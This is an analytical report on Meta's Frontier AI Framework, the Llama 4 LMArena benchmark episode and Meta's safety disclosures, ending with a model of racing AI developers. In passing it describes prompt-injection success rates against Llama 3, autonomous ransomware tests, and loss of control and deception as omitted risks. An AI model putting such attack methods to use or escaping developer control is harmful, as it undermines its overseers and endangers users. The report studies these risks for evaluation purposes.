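The framework applies to "frontier AI", which Meta describes in two ways. The opening section copies the Seoul wording and covers Meta's forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The appendix defines frontier AI as models that "exceed" those capabilities.

The opening section covers a model that draws level with the world's best, but with the word missing, the appendix would promise nothing about a model until it took the lead. The omission may be a drafting slip, since Meta says in the opening section that its scope follows the Seoul commitments. Like those commitments, even the wider version leaves out a model that is clearly behind. Whether a close follower like Llama 3.1 "matches" the most advanced models depends on which test you choose.

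Meta could defend a narrow scope by saying that a weaker model adds little risk. That argument depends on what people can do with the stronger models. It also depends on whether a model that is behind in general is also behind in the areas that matter for risk, since a model could be mediocre at conversation but excellent at finding software flaws.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a later proposal for open-weight models, uses a wider definition than Meta's. It covers models that "approach or match" the frontier in areas relevant to risk.

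Meta has applied its thresholds to at least one model that neither definition clearly covers. Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model for programming research. It is quite small, and its specialised purpose makes it a poor fit for the appendix, which covers only general-purpose models. Meta tested it anyway, in both of the framework's domains, and compared it with three other open-weight models. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model solved 10 of 40 professional hacking challenges in at least one of ten attempts, while the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully took over any of ten practice machines, even with detailed hints. Meta also found the model no better than the others on chemical and biological tests, and classed its risk as moderate.

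The hacking results support that classification, since a model that fails three-quarters of such challenges is far less reliable than a professional. But Meta did not test whether someone could make the model more dangerous by fine-tuning it. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, which is a large assumption about a model that anyone can download and retrain. Meta said it intended to look at fine-tuning in future.

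In this case, Meta was willing to apply the framework more widely than its wording required. If Meta had skipped these tests, it could have pointed to the definition and said that it had broken no promise, which is a tempting option for a company that is behind and in a hurry. The question became practical two months after the framework appeared, when Meta released Llama 4.

### How people received it

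Some people who follow these policies closely were pleasantly surprised that Meta committed so firmly to holding back dangerous models. The Center for AI Policy called this a "refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned hard for open release, though it noted that Meta had already promised in Seoul to publish a framework of this kind.

In March 2025, METR looked for nine common elements in twelve companies' written policies and found eight of them in Meta's. Meta was one of seven companies with conditions for halting development. The missing element was a clear account of when and how often Meta would run its tests, though METR credited it with that too in its December edition.

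Stelling and colleagues also ranked Meta fairly well. It scored only 21% overall but came fourth of twelve, behind Anthropic on 34%, OpenAI on 33% and the Emirati company G42, whose policy SaferAI had helped to write, on 24%. They gave Meta the top score for modelling how a catastrophe might happen. They also found that only Meta had both a clear commitment to pause development and a clear process for deciding when to do so, though the same process lets Meta move a model from critical to high risk.

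Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure what companies wrote down. The scores put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also looks at companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The most common complaint was that Meta left out loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. All six outcomes in the framework involve people misusing a model. The Center for AI Policy found this strange when experts expected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to be a major trend of the year. METR's March comparison shows that OpenAI's policy covered models acting autonomously and Google DeepMind's covered models that deceive their developers. Meta's framework mentions deception only as something that could make test results unreliable, and automated AI research only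 as something that could make a model more capable in the areas Meta already tests.

Meta's criteria may explain why the framework left out loss of control. Meta wanted scenarios it could simulate, and in early 2025 it was easier to simulate a hacker using a model than a model escaping control. But as Stelling and colleagues observed, Meta never explained why the risks it excluded failed its criteria. Meta added loss of control in the framework's 2026 successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

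Another objection is that the high and critical risk levels are hard to tell apart. Criminals already run long scams by hand, so a model that makes those scams much cheaper gives uplift, which makes it high risk. But Meta's scam scenario is about running scams for much less than they cost on the black market, so the same saving could mean that the model enables the scenario, which makes it critical. The other two cybersecurity scenarios also depend on cost or speed. In the scenario for new biological weapons, the group only has to work "meaningfully" faster, which is almost a definition of uplift.

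The distinction between high and critical risk works better for the other biological and chemical scenarios. If a model helps an unskilled group through several steps but the group still fails, the model is high risk, not critical. So the objection is right about roughly half of Meta's eight scenarios. Confusion between the two levels shouldn't lead to a dangerous release, because Meta promises not to release a model at either level, but it does affect whether Meta has to stop development.

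The Center for AI Policy's broadest criticism was that nothing in US law required Meta to keep its promises. California's SB 53 has since changed that somewhat. According to Stelling and colleagues, it requires large AI developers to publish frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own policy, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A violation of version 1.1 would have been especially hard to prove, because Meta's own leaders decided whether uplift was significant and could revise the scenarios when a model reached the critical threshold.

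## What went wrong with the Llama 4 benchmark results?

While Meta was finishing its safety framework in the winter of 2024–25, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek overtook Llama among open-weight models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek said it did as well as the models behind ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. *Meta Superintelligence* (Dylan Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) called losing the open-weight lead to DeepSeek "the real wake-up call" for Meta.

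### The pressure on the Llama team

Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study DeepSeek, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Two tried to work out how DeepSeek had made training and running its models so cheap. The third looked into what data DeepSeek had used, and the fourth considered redesigning Llama to resemble DeepSeek's models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model might beat even the next Llama. Meta said publicly that it regularly evaluates all competing models and was excited about Llama 4.

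The Decoder's *Deepseek puts pressure on Meta with open source AI models* (2025) also reported on an anonymous post on Teamblind, a forum for verified employees of large technology companies. The writer claimed that DeepSeek's V3 had already beaten the unreleased Llama 4 on benchmarks, and that one department head at Meta earned more than DeepSeek had spent on training. The post is weak evidence about the scores because nobody can check it, but it fits what The Information heard from two other employees.

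At the end of January, Zuckerberg told investors that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive with closed ones and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2025). Outsiders could now build on DeepSeek's models instead of Llama, which threatened Meta's case for giving Llama away. Meta then delayed Llama 4 several times because the model missed the company's own benchmark targets, according to a report cited in The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, Open-Weight Multimodal Models* (2025).

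### The April launch

Meta released two Llama 4 models on Saturday 5 April 2025 and previewed a third. All three use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. A computer still has to hold the whole model in memory, but it does much less work per token.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Status at launch |
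|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | Released |
| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | Released |
| Behemoth | Nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | Still training |

Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), said that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on many benchmarks and roughly matched DeepSeek's V3 on reasoning and coding, while using less than half as many parameters per token. It said Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once. It called Behemoth, a teacher for the smaller models, one of the smartest language models in the world, but claimed the best performance for it only among "non-reasoning models", which excluded R1.

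The post also reported a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. That score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How votes become a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, LMArena's main leaderboard, types in any question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then learns which models wrote the answers, as the paper *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains. The site has no answer key, so it measures which answers people prefer, which are not always the correct ones.

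The ratings work much like those in chess. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)).

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 1417 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. In December 2023, for example, GPT-4 Turbo had 1217 points and the largest Llama 2 chat model had 1069. With that 148-point lead, GPT-4 Turbo should win about 70% of votes between the two.

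The site first updated its ratings after each vote, as chess federations do after each game. That same month it switched to the Bradley–Terry method, which finds the ratings that best explain all the votes together, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The new method makes two assumptions that matter for what Meta did. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which announced the change, says the method assumes that a model does not change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also assumes a fair sample of results for each model.

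### The version that scored 1417

In its launch post, Meta attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version" of Maverick. The leaderboard listed this version as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Users soon noticed that it behaved differently from the Maverick they had downloaded.

Meta had mentioned the experimental version, but in a misleading way. The sentence that gave the score also praised Maverick's "performance to cost ratio", so Meta used one model's rating to advertise another's value for money. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Meta did not tell readers the score belonged to a different version from the one they could download. The article also noted in Meta's favour that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the label "Experimental" was accurate. When The Verge asked about it, Meta answered that it experiments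 with many versions.

By 8 April, LMArena had published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests, with the questions, answers and votes. It said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It also said Meta should have made clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules and added the downloadable Maverick to the site.

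The experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and many emojis, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena's style control setting estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect. With the setting on, the experimental Maverick fell from second place to fifth. In a later analysis of tone, Arena's *Sentiment Control* found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate that a 100-point lead would produce, though it notes that some of the positive answers may also have been better. The experimental Maverick was among the models that lost places when the site controlled for tone and emojis as well as length and formatting.

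By 12 April the released Maverick had its own place on the leaderboard, which was 32nd.

Many of the models in the 30 places between the two versions had very similar scores, so the drop in rank makes the gap look larger than it was. If the released version was 100 points below the experimental one, people comparing the two directly would have chosen the experimental one 64% of the time. At 150 points, the figure would be 70%. The released version would still have won about a third of the comparisons, but Meta had advertised a ranking near the top, and the released version did not have one.

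### How good was the released model?

Llama 4's 32nd place on LMArena may understate how useful the model was. The Decoder pointed out that Qwen 2.5, an older Chinese model, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time, so the rankings were not a reliable guide to usefulness.

Maverick did better on tests with right and wrong answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on an index of seven benchmarks, against 50 for GPT-4o and 53 for an updated DeepSeek V3. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 the research group was tracking when it was released, level with DeepSeek V3. Maverick scored 67% on difficult science questions, compared with 51% for the largest Llama 3.1. Meta's claim to have roughly matched DeepSeek V3 was therefore defensible overall.

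It was harder to defend for coding. On Aider Polyglot, a test of programming in several languages, Epoch AI lists Maverick at 16%, while Willison had reported 48% for DeepSeek V3 in January. The claims about long documents held up worst. The website Fiction.live tests whether models can follow a complicated story, including who knows what at each point. With 120,000 tokens of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6% right, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%, though Meta had advertised Scout as able to handle more than eighty times that much text.

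Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the mixed results on the companies and services running the models. He wrote that Meta had "dropped the models as soon as they were ready" and that others would need several days to set them up properly. Setup problems can explain some of the bad early reports, but not the difference on LMArena, because Meta had deliberately entered a different model there.

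In January 2026, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told the journalist Alex Heath that Llama 4 was a "disappointment" and "wasn't amazing at anything" (Finviz, *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth calls Llama 4 a disappointment*, 2026). A respectable model that was cheap to run would have been a decent result for most companies, but Zuckerberg had said Llama 4 would lead the field.

### Twenty-seven private versions

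Three weeks after the launch, Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had been testing many more versions of its models on LMArena than the public could see. They analysed about 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find the private versions, they collected another 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for models with anonymous names.

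The researchers found 27 privately tested models from Meta on LMArena, all in March, just before Llama 4 came out. They found 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from universities. Including LMArena's separate leaderboard for questions about images brought Meta's total to 43. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* (2025), LMArena confirmed that it had helped Meta test Llama 4 before release and said it had done the same for many other developers.

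Private testing can help a company with several candidate models learn which one people like. The complaint was that a developer could test many versions and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues tried this themselves. Several of them worked at Cohere, which makes its own open-weight models and competes on the same leaderboard, so they could submit models as any developer would. They entered two copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

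LMArena replied that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can enter many times and publish only the best result benefits from this noise.

### What the best of 27 is worth

If Meta's 27 versions had all had the same true rating, their measured scores would still have differed, because different people would have voted on different questions. We assume these measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*.

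Each version has a 97.7% chance of scoring less than 2*s* above its true rating. The chance that all 27 do is 0.977²⁷, or a little over one half, so there is nearly an even chance that at least one version scores more than 2*s* too high. An exact calculation shows that the highest score is, on average, 2.0*s* above the true rating. A company that published only that score would gain about two standard deviations without improving anything.

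The gain from picking the best version depends on *s*, which shrinks as votes accumulate. The scores of Cohere's identical copies had margins of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, *s* was 10 or 11 points, and the best of 27 would gain about 21. LMArena ran its own simulation and found a gain of around 11 points for the best of 50 identical versions after 3,000 votes. That implies an *s* of about 5 and a gain of about 10 points for the best of 27.

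Singh and colleagues also reported much bigger gains from a simulation in which the versions differed in quality. They put the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, since testing more versions should give a bigger gain. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result.

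| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 51.6% | LMArena's simulation, best of 50 identical versions |
| 17 | 52.4% | Cohere's two identical copies |
| 38 | 55.4% | Two versions of Cohere's larger model |
| 50 | 57.1% | Simulation by Singh and colleagues, 20 versions |
| 100 | 64.0% | Simulation by Singh and colleagues, 10 versions |

LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds little. Ten or twenty points can move a model past a few rivals, but are unlikely to take it from 32nd place to second. The effect of luck also fades, because LMArena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, and these gradually correct a score that started too high. But that takes time, and a model gets most of its publicity on the first day. LMArena had been publishing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from before its release. After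 the criticism, it planned to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, as Meta had with 27.

LMArena made a better argument in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7* (2025). It argued that picking a version is not cheating if that version really is better than the others, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable when the developer releases that model. LMArena said its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. But Meta published the score of a version tuned to please voters and released a different one, so its users did not benefit from the selection.

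Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions. They showed that Meta could pick the best of 27, but not that the experimental Maverick was the top scorer or even one of the 27. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply didn't address the incentive created by being able to pick the best score. He also thought that hiding the other scores deprived people of useful information about how well a developer was doing. That seems right, since it would have been useful to know if 26 versions of Llama 4 had scored badly.

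Entering more versions of a model on LMArena also lets a company collect more user prompts. The share of prompts Cohere could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it had three versions on the site instead of one. Singh and colleagues then trained a model on different amounts of LMArena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the same style. Its win rate rose from 23.5% with no LMArena data to 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the training mix. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not apply to the real leaderboard. Nobody has shown how Meta used the data from its own tests.

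### What is proven, and what Meta denied

Conclusive evidence shows that Meta advertised Maverick with another version's score. Meta mentioned the experimental version in its own post, LMArena confirmed that Meta had customised it, and the released model did far worse under the same voting system. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* (2025), Meta defended itself by saying it had never hidden the variant.

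A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. A model that has seen the questions and answers can score well by remembering them, so its score no longer shows whether it can solve new problems. Al-Dahle replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", and no public evidence has proved him wrong. Benchmark questions circulate online, and developers can collect them by accident along with other training text, so any company's scores may be somewhat too high. The gap on LMArena is not evidence for or against deliberate training on test questions, because LMArena has no fixed set of questions to memorise.

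In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who was leaving to start his own company, supported the accusation of manipulation. He told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He said Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved.

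LeCun's account supports the complaint about switching versions and broadens it, since he spoke of benchmarks in the plural. If Meta also chose a different version for each of its other tests, then no single model achieved all the results in its table. But he did not say that anyone had trained on test questions. He was also leaving on bad terms, so he may not have felt generous. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* (2026) noted that Meta's use of different models became known almost immediately after the release. His interview mattered mainly because a senior person at Meta had now admitted it.

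The timing suggests that competition contributed to the decision to enter the experimental version. Meta had promised to lead, missed its own targets, and released the models on a Saturday because, Zuckerberg said, that was when they were ready. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek was the reason. Singh and colleagues found that Google, which already had good models, also tested many private versions.

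### Was this a safety failure?

Meta was not candid: it exaggerated how good its model was. By itself, this put nobody in more danger, since it only meant that a chatbot ranked second instead of 32nd. The usual fear about a hurried release is that a company will understate how dangerous a model is.

The benchmark episode still matters for safety because Meta's framework relies on Meta's own tests. A safety result is useful only if the company tested the version it released, and extra training to make a model more agreeable can also change what it refuses to do. There is no evidence that Meta switched versions in its safety tests for Llama 4. But Meta was careless about the difference between the tested and released versions in its advertising, so outsiders have a reason to ask for proof.

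The exaggeration also makes it harder to tell whether the framework, which covers only frontier models, applied to Maverick. Maverick had a good claim to be a frontier model based on Meta's launch post, but not based on the released model's place on the leaderboard. A company could describe a model as a leader to customers and as a follower when asked about its safety obligations.

Publishing the weights made Meta's claim much easier to check. LMArena could put the downloadable Maverick on its site within days, and others could run it on tests that Meta hadn't chosen. Closed models are harder to check because their developers can withdraw them. In 2023, LMSYS found that two versions of GPT-4 had ratings of 1201 and 1152, after OpenAI had automatically moved users from the earlier version to the later one. To investigate, LMSYS had to bring the older version back online, which it could do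 only while OpenAI still offered it. Meta can't withdraw the released Maverick, so anyone can repeat the tests on it, but not on the version that scored 1417, because Meta never published that version's weights.

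## How well was Llama 4 tested and documented for safety?

Meta published short descriptions of its safety tests for Llama 4 but almost none of the results. This makes its safety claims harder to check than its claims about the model's abilities, which anyone could test by downloading the model. Meta had published much more about Llama 3.1 the summer before.

### What Meta published about Llama 3.1

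The Llama 3.1 models came with a long research paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Besides the two uplift studies, on hacking and on chemical and biological attacks, it reported many smaller tests, some with unflattering results. The 405-billion-parameter model complied with 10.4% of prompts designed to make it run malicious code, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text the model is reading, worked against the largest model 21.7% of the time. On average, Llama 3 was more vulnerable to these attacks than GPT-4 Turbo or Google's Gemini Pro.

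Meta's researchers also tried to get the models to carry out a ransomware attack on their own. They gave each model control of one computer and pointed it at another with known security flaws. In 20 runs with the smaller model and 23 with the larger one, the models were good at finding open ports and network services but never broke in. Meta described the set-up in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) and published the code so others could repeat the test.

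These numbers were useful to people deciding how to use Llama. For example, a business that wanted the model to read emails from strangers could see that the model needed extra protection against hidden instructions.

The paper had gaps too. In the chemical and biological study, Meta gave the teams using Llama access to web search, code tools and a library of hundreds of scientific papers, but it published neither the scores nor the number of teams. It said a preliminary study had shown that the sample was large enough, which readers have to take on trust. Meta also compared Llama's handling of harmful requests with that of competitors, but it used private tests and did not name the competitors.

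### What Meta published about Llama 4

For Llama 4, Meta published a launch post, a model card and a new version of its safety filter. The OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no research paper. A delay after launch would not have been unusual, since the Llama 3 paper came out three months after the first Llama 3 models.

The launch post's section on safeguards mostly describes methods, such as a program that simulates a moderately skilled attacker over several turns of conversation, which frees human testers to look for newer problems. The section's only figures are about political bias. For instance, Meta reported that Llama 4 refused to answer fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

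Meta discussed more serious dangers in a passage of the model card on "critical risks". The *Meta Transparency Report* by CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, reproduces the passage. CRFM scored Meta's documentation of Llama 4 on a long list of questions, giving one point or none for each.

| Risk | What Meta said it examined | Conclusion it gave | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons | Whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase attackers' ability to plan or carry out an attack | None | None |
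| Child safety | Whether the model could produce output that puts children at risk | None, though Meta used the findings in further training | None |
| Cyberattacks | Whether the model could automate attacks, or find and exploit security flaws | No risk "plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes" | None |

In the same card, Meta reported scores on more than a dozen tests of ability, including mathematics, coding and reading charts. Stanford CRFM therefore gave Meta the point for publishing results on what the model can do. Meta got another point for naming the risks it had considered, but none for publishing results on those risks, naming outside testers, or showing how much its safeguards had helped.

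The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, compared Llama 4 with the best models of six other developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*. The institute said Meta's account of its weapons and hacking tests had "minimal details" and no quantitative results.

| Developer and model | Pages in model card or report | Pages on the most serious risks | Outside testing before release |
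|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | 122 | 36 | Two government institutes and one other group |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 | 16 | Two government institutes and three other groups |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | Yes, but testers not named |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | None reported |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 | 0 | None reported |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 12.5 | 0 | None reported |
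| xAI, Grok 3 | No card found | 0 | None reported |

The differences in page count are large and match differences in content, though page counts are a crude measure and the Anthropic and OpenAI documents each cover two models. Google, whose document was the shortest of the three leaders', still reported scores for hacking, weapons knowledge, AI research and deception. Meta reported nothing on AI research or deception. It did more than the other trailing developers in the table, three of which published nothing about testing for weapons or hacking.

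The institute also looked for uplift trials with human volunteers and found one only at Anthropic. Meta was in the same position as OpenAI and Google, but unlike them it had made such trials central to the safety case for its previous generation of models.

### Did Meta say Llama 4 was below its own threshold?

Two months before the launch, Meta promised in its Frontier AI Framework not to release a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophe. It didn't publish a finding that Llama 4 was below that threshold.

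The conclusion about cyberattacks comes closest. Its wording follows the framework's method of modelling threats and then testing for the abilities they require, which suggests that Meta put Llama 4 through at least part of the process. But under the framework, a model is high risk if it would significantly help someone towards a catastrophe, even if it would not enable one. The finding that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable a catastrophe therefore rules out the critical level but not the high level.

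For chemical and biological weapons, Meta asked the right question, whether Llama 4 would meaningfully increase what attackers could do, but it didn't report the answer.

If Meta applied its Frontier AI Framework to Llama 4 and followed it, its leaders must have judged the model to be moderate risk, because they released it. But Meta could also have decided that Llama 4 wasn't advanced enough for the framework to cover it.

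Meta did not break a written promise by leaving the finding out, because its framework did not commit it to publishing a model's risk level or the evidence for it. Meta said only that it planned "to continue sharing relevant information" about how it develops and evaluates models, for example in model cards and research papers. Uplift studies were also optional, since Meta wrote that its deeper evaluations "may include" them.

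Meta could have stated Llama 4's risk level in a sentence with very little effort. It later published a risk level for Code World Model, a research model less than a tenth of Maverick's size, and in 2026 it began publishing long preparedness reports on its Muse models.

### Unpublished tests and missing tests

Meta may have done much more testing than it described. A zero from Stanford CRFM means only that Meta didn't disclose the information. Meta could have earned the point on outside testing by stating that nobody outside the company had tested the model. Similarly, the Future of Life Institute lists no uplift trial for Llama 4 because Meta didn't report one.

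The lack of a published uplift study for Llama 4 is some evidence that Meta had no reassuring result to report, since it had published reassuring studies for Llama 3.1 and another would have helped it answer critics of open release. The simplest explanation is that Meta didn't run a comparable study, but it may have run one and got a less clear result, or never written it up. Security is a poor reason to withhold the overall result of a weapons test, even if it is a good reason to withhold the details, because Meta had published overall results the year before without giving attackers anything useful.

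Meta had already delayed Llama 4 several times when it released the model, and it disclosed less about it than about Llama 3.1. If Meta left out test results to save time, it cut corners, even if the tests themselves were thorough. But no public evidence shows whether that was the reason, or whether the testing was also weaker.

### The grades

The Future of Life Institute has graded Meta four times. For the July 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Six outside experts gave each company letter grades in areas they knew about, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and a D as 1. The figures for the first edition come from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and the later ones come from the institute's reports, including the *AI Safety Index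 Winter 2025* (2025) and the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

| Edition | Meta overall | Meta's place | Anthropic (first) | Meta on risk assessment | Meta on safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F (0.65) | 6th of 6 | C (2.13) | D+ | F |
| July 2025 | D (1.06) | 5th of 7 | C+ (2.64) | D | D+ |
| December 2025 | D (1.10) | 6th of 8 | C+ (2.67) | D | D+ |
| July 2026 | D+ (1.32) | 4th of 9 | C+ (2.66) | D+ | C- |

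Meta's overall grade rose in the first half of 2025, partly because it had published a framework. Its risk assessment grade, which depends on the tests a company reports for its current best model, fell from D+ to D once that model was Llama 4. The drop is small, and the panel and indicators had also changed, so it would be weak evidence without the documents themselves.

The overall ranking can be misleading. In July 2025, xAI finished above Meta with 1.23 points, although it got an F for risk assessment and the institute found no model card for Grok 3. It did better than Meta on governance and information sharing. Meta later rose from sixth place to fourth, but it would have come fourth in July 2026 even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had fallen below that score.

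Meta had improved somewhat by then. The Future of Life Institute reported that Meta had carried out more internal and external evaluations, and Meta answered the institute's survey, which it hadn't done in July 2025. Reviewers still complained that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds and had weakened its commitment to pause development. That edition used evidence up to June 2026, so it is weak evidence about Llama 4.

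The institute admits that it relies mainly on public information, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests carefully and publishes nothing will get a bad grade. The grades also reflect the reviewers' opinions about open release. In July 2025, the panel criticised Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for publishing weights, which lets people remove a model's protections, but gave them some credit because users can run the models privately. A reviewer who thinks open release makes AI safer would have given Meta a better grade on the same evidence.

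SaferAI's ratings cover only written promises. Stelling and colleagues adapted their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored 21%, slightly above the median of 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The criteria are demanding, and a company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score only 51%.

Meta's SaferAI score does not depend on how many results the company published for Llama 4. SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's are also not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's analysis in its own assessment of frameworks.

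### Meta's tools and the case for outside inspection

Meta gives away safety tools that other developers can use with any model. The version of the Llama Guard filter released with Llama 4 can check images as well as text. Prompt Guard looks for attempts to trick a model, including prompt injection. CyberSecEval tests models for hacking ability and insecure code.

There is good evidence that Meta's Llama Guard filter works, at least in the company's own tests. The Llama 3 paper reported that Llama Guard 3 cut harmful answers by 65% on average. In English it cut them by 86% but roughly doubled the number of harmless requests the system refused. In Italian it cut harmful answers by 48% and increased mistaken refusals by 29%. Meta published both measures, so developers could decide whether the protection justified the extra refusals.

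Tools such as Llama Guard help people who want to run Llama safely, but they don't show how dangerous Llama 4 is when someone runs it without them. Stanford CRFM declined to count Llama Guard as a safeguard within Llama 4 because it is a separate model that checks inputs and outputs.

Meta wrote in its framework that publishing models allows "the broader community to independently assess the capabilities of our models". One example of such testing is Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which combines five sets of questions, mostly about whether a model refuses harmful requests, and gives a score from 0 to 1. According to the Future of Life Institute, Maverick averaged 0.91, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI's o3 got 0.98. On the hardest set, which includes attempts to trick the model, Maverick scored 0.66, compared with 0.92 for Claude 4 Opus and 0.47 for DeepSeek's R1.

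This is a respectable result, and it came from outside Meta. But Stanford tested closed models in the same way, so the test did not require access to the weights. It also measured whether Llama 4 refuses harmful requests, not whether the model could help with an attack after someone trained the refusals away.

Outsiders with the weights can study that second question, but they would need weapons specialists, volunteers and a lot of money to repeat what Meta did for Llama 3.1. They also can't fully check Meta's judgement against its own framework, because Meta kept the detailed threat scenarios and most of the list of dangerous abilities private. Unless Meta gives them earlier access, they can only start after the release, when Meta can no longer withdraw the weights.

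## How does releasing weights change what counts as cutting corners?

The harm from cutting corners on safety depends partly on whether the developer can make up for the lapse later, which is often possible with a closed model but mostly isn't once it publishes the weights.

### A model of the race

The best-known explanation of why AI developers cut corners comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They imagined *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

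*c* − *s*.

The highest score wins, so a reckless team can beat a more capable one. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels have no direct effect.

A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, from 0 (nobody minds who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

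In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s*, and one lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so it gains *seε*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and those wins are now more dangerous, so it loses *ε*/*n*. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

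Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. The formulas below apply when *μ* is small, which means precautions matter a lot compared with capability. The last two columns give the chance of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) | 50% | 80% |
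| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *x* is the winner's capability | 1 − *μn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | 67% | 83% |
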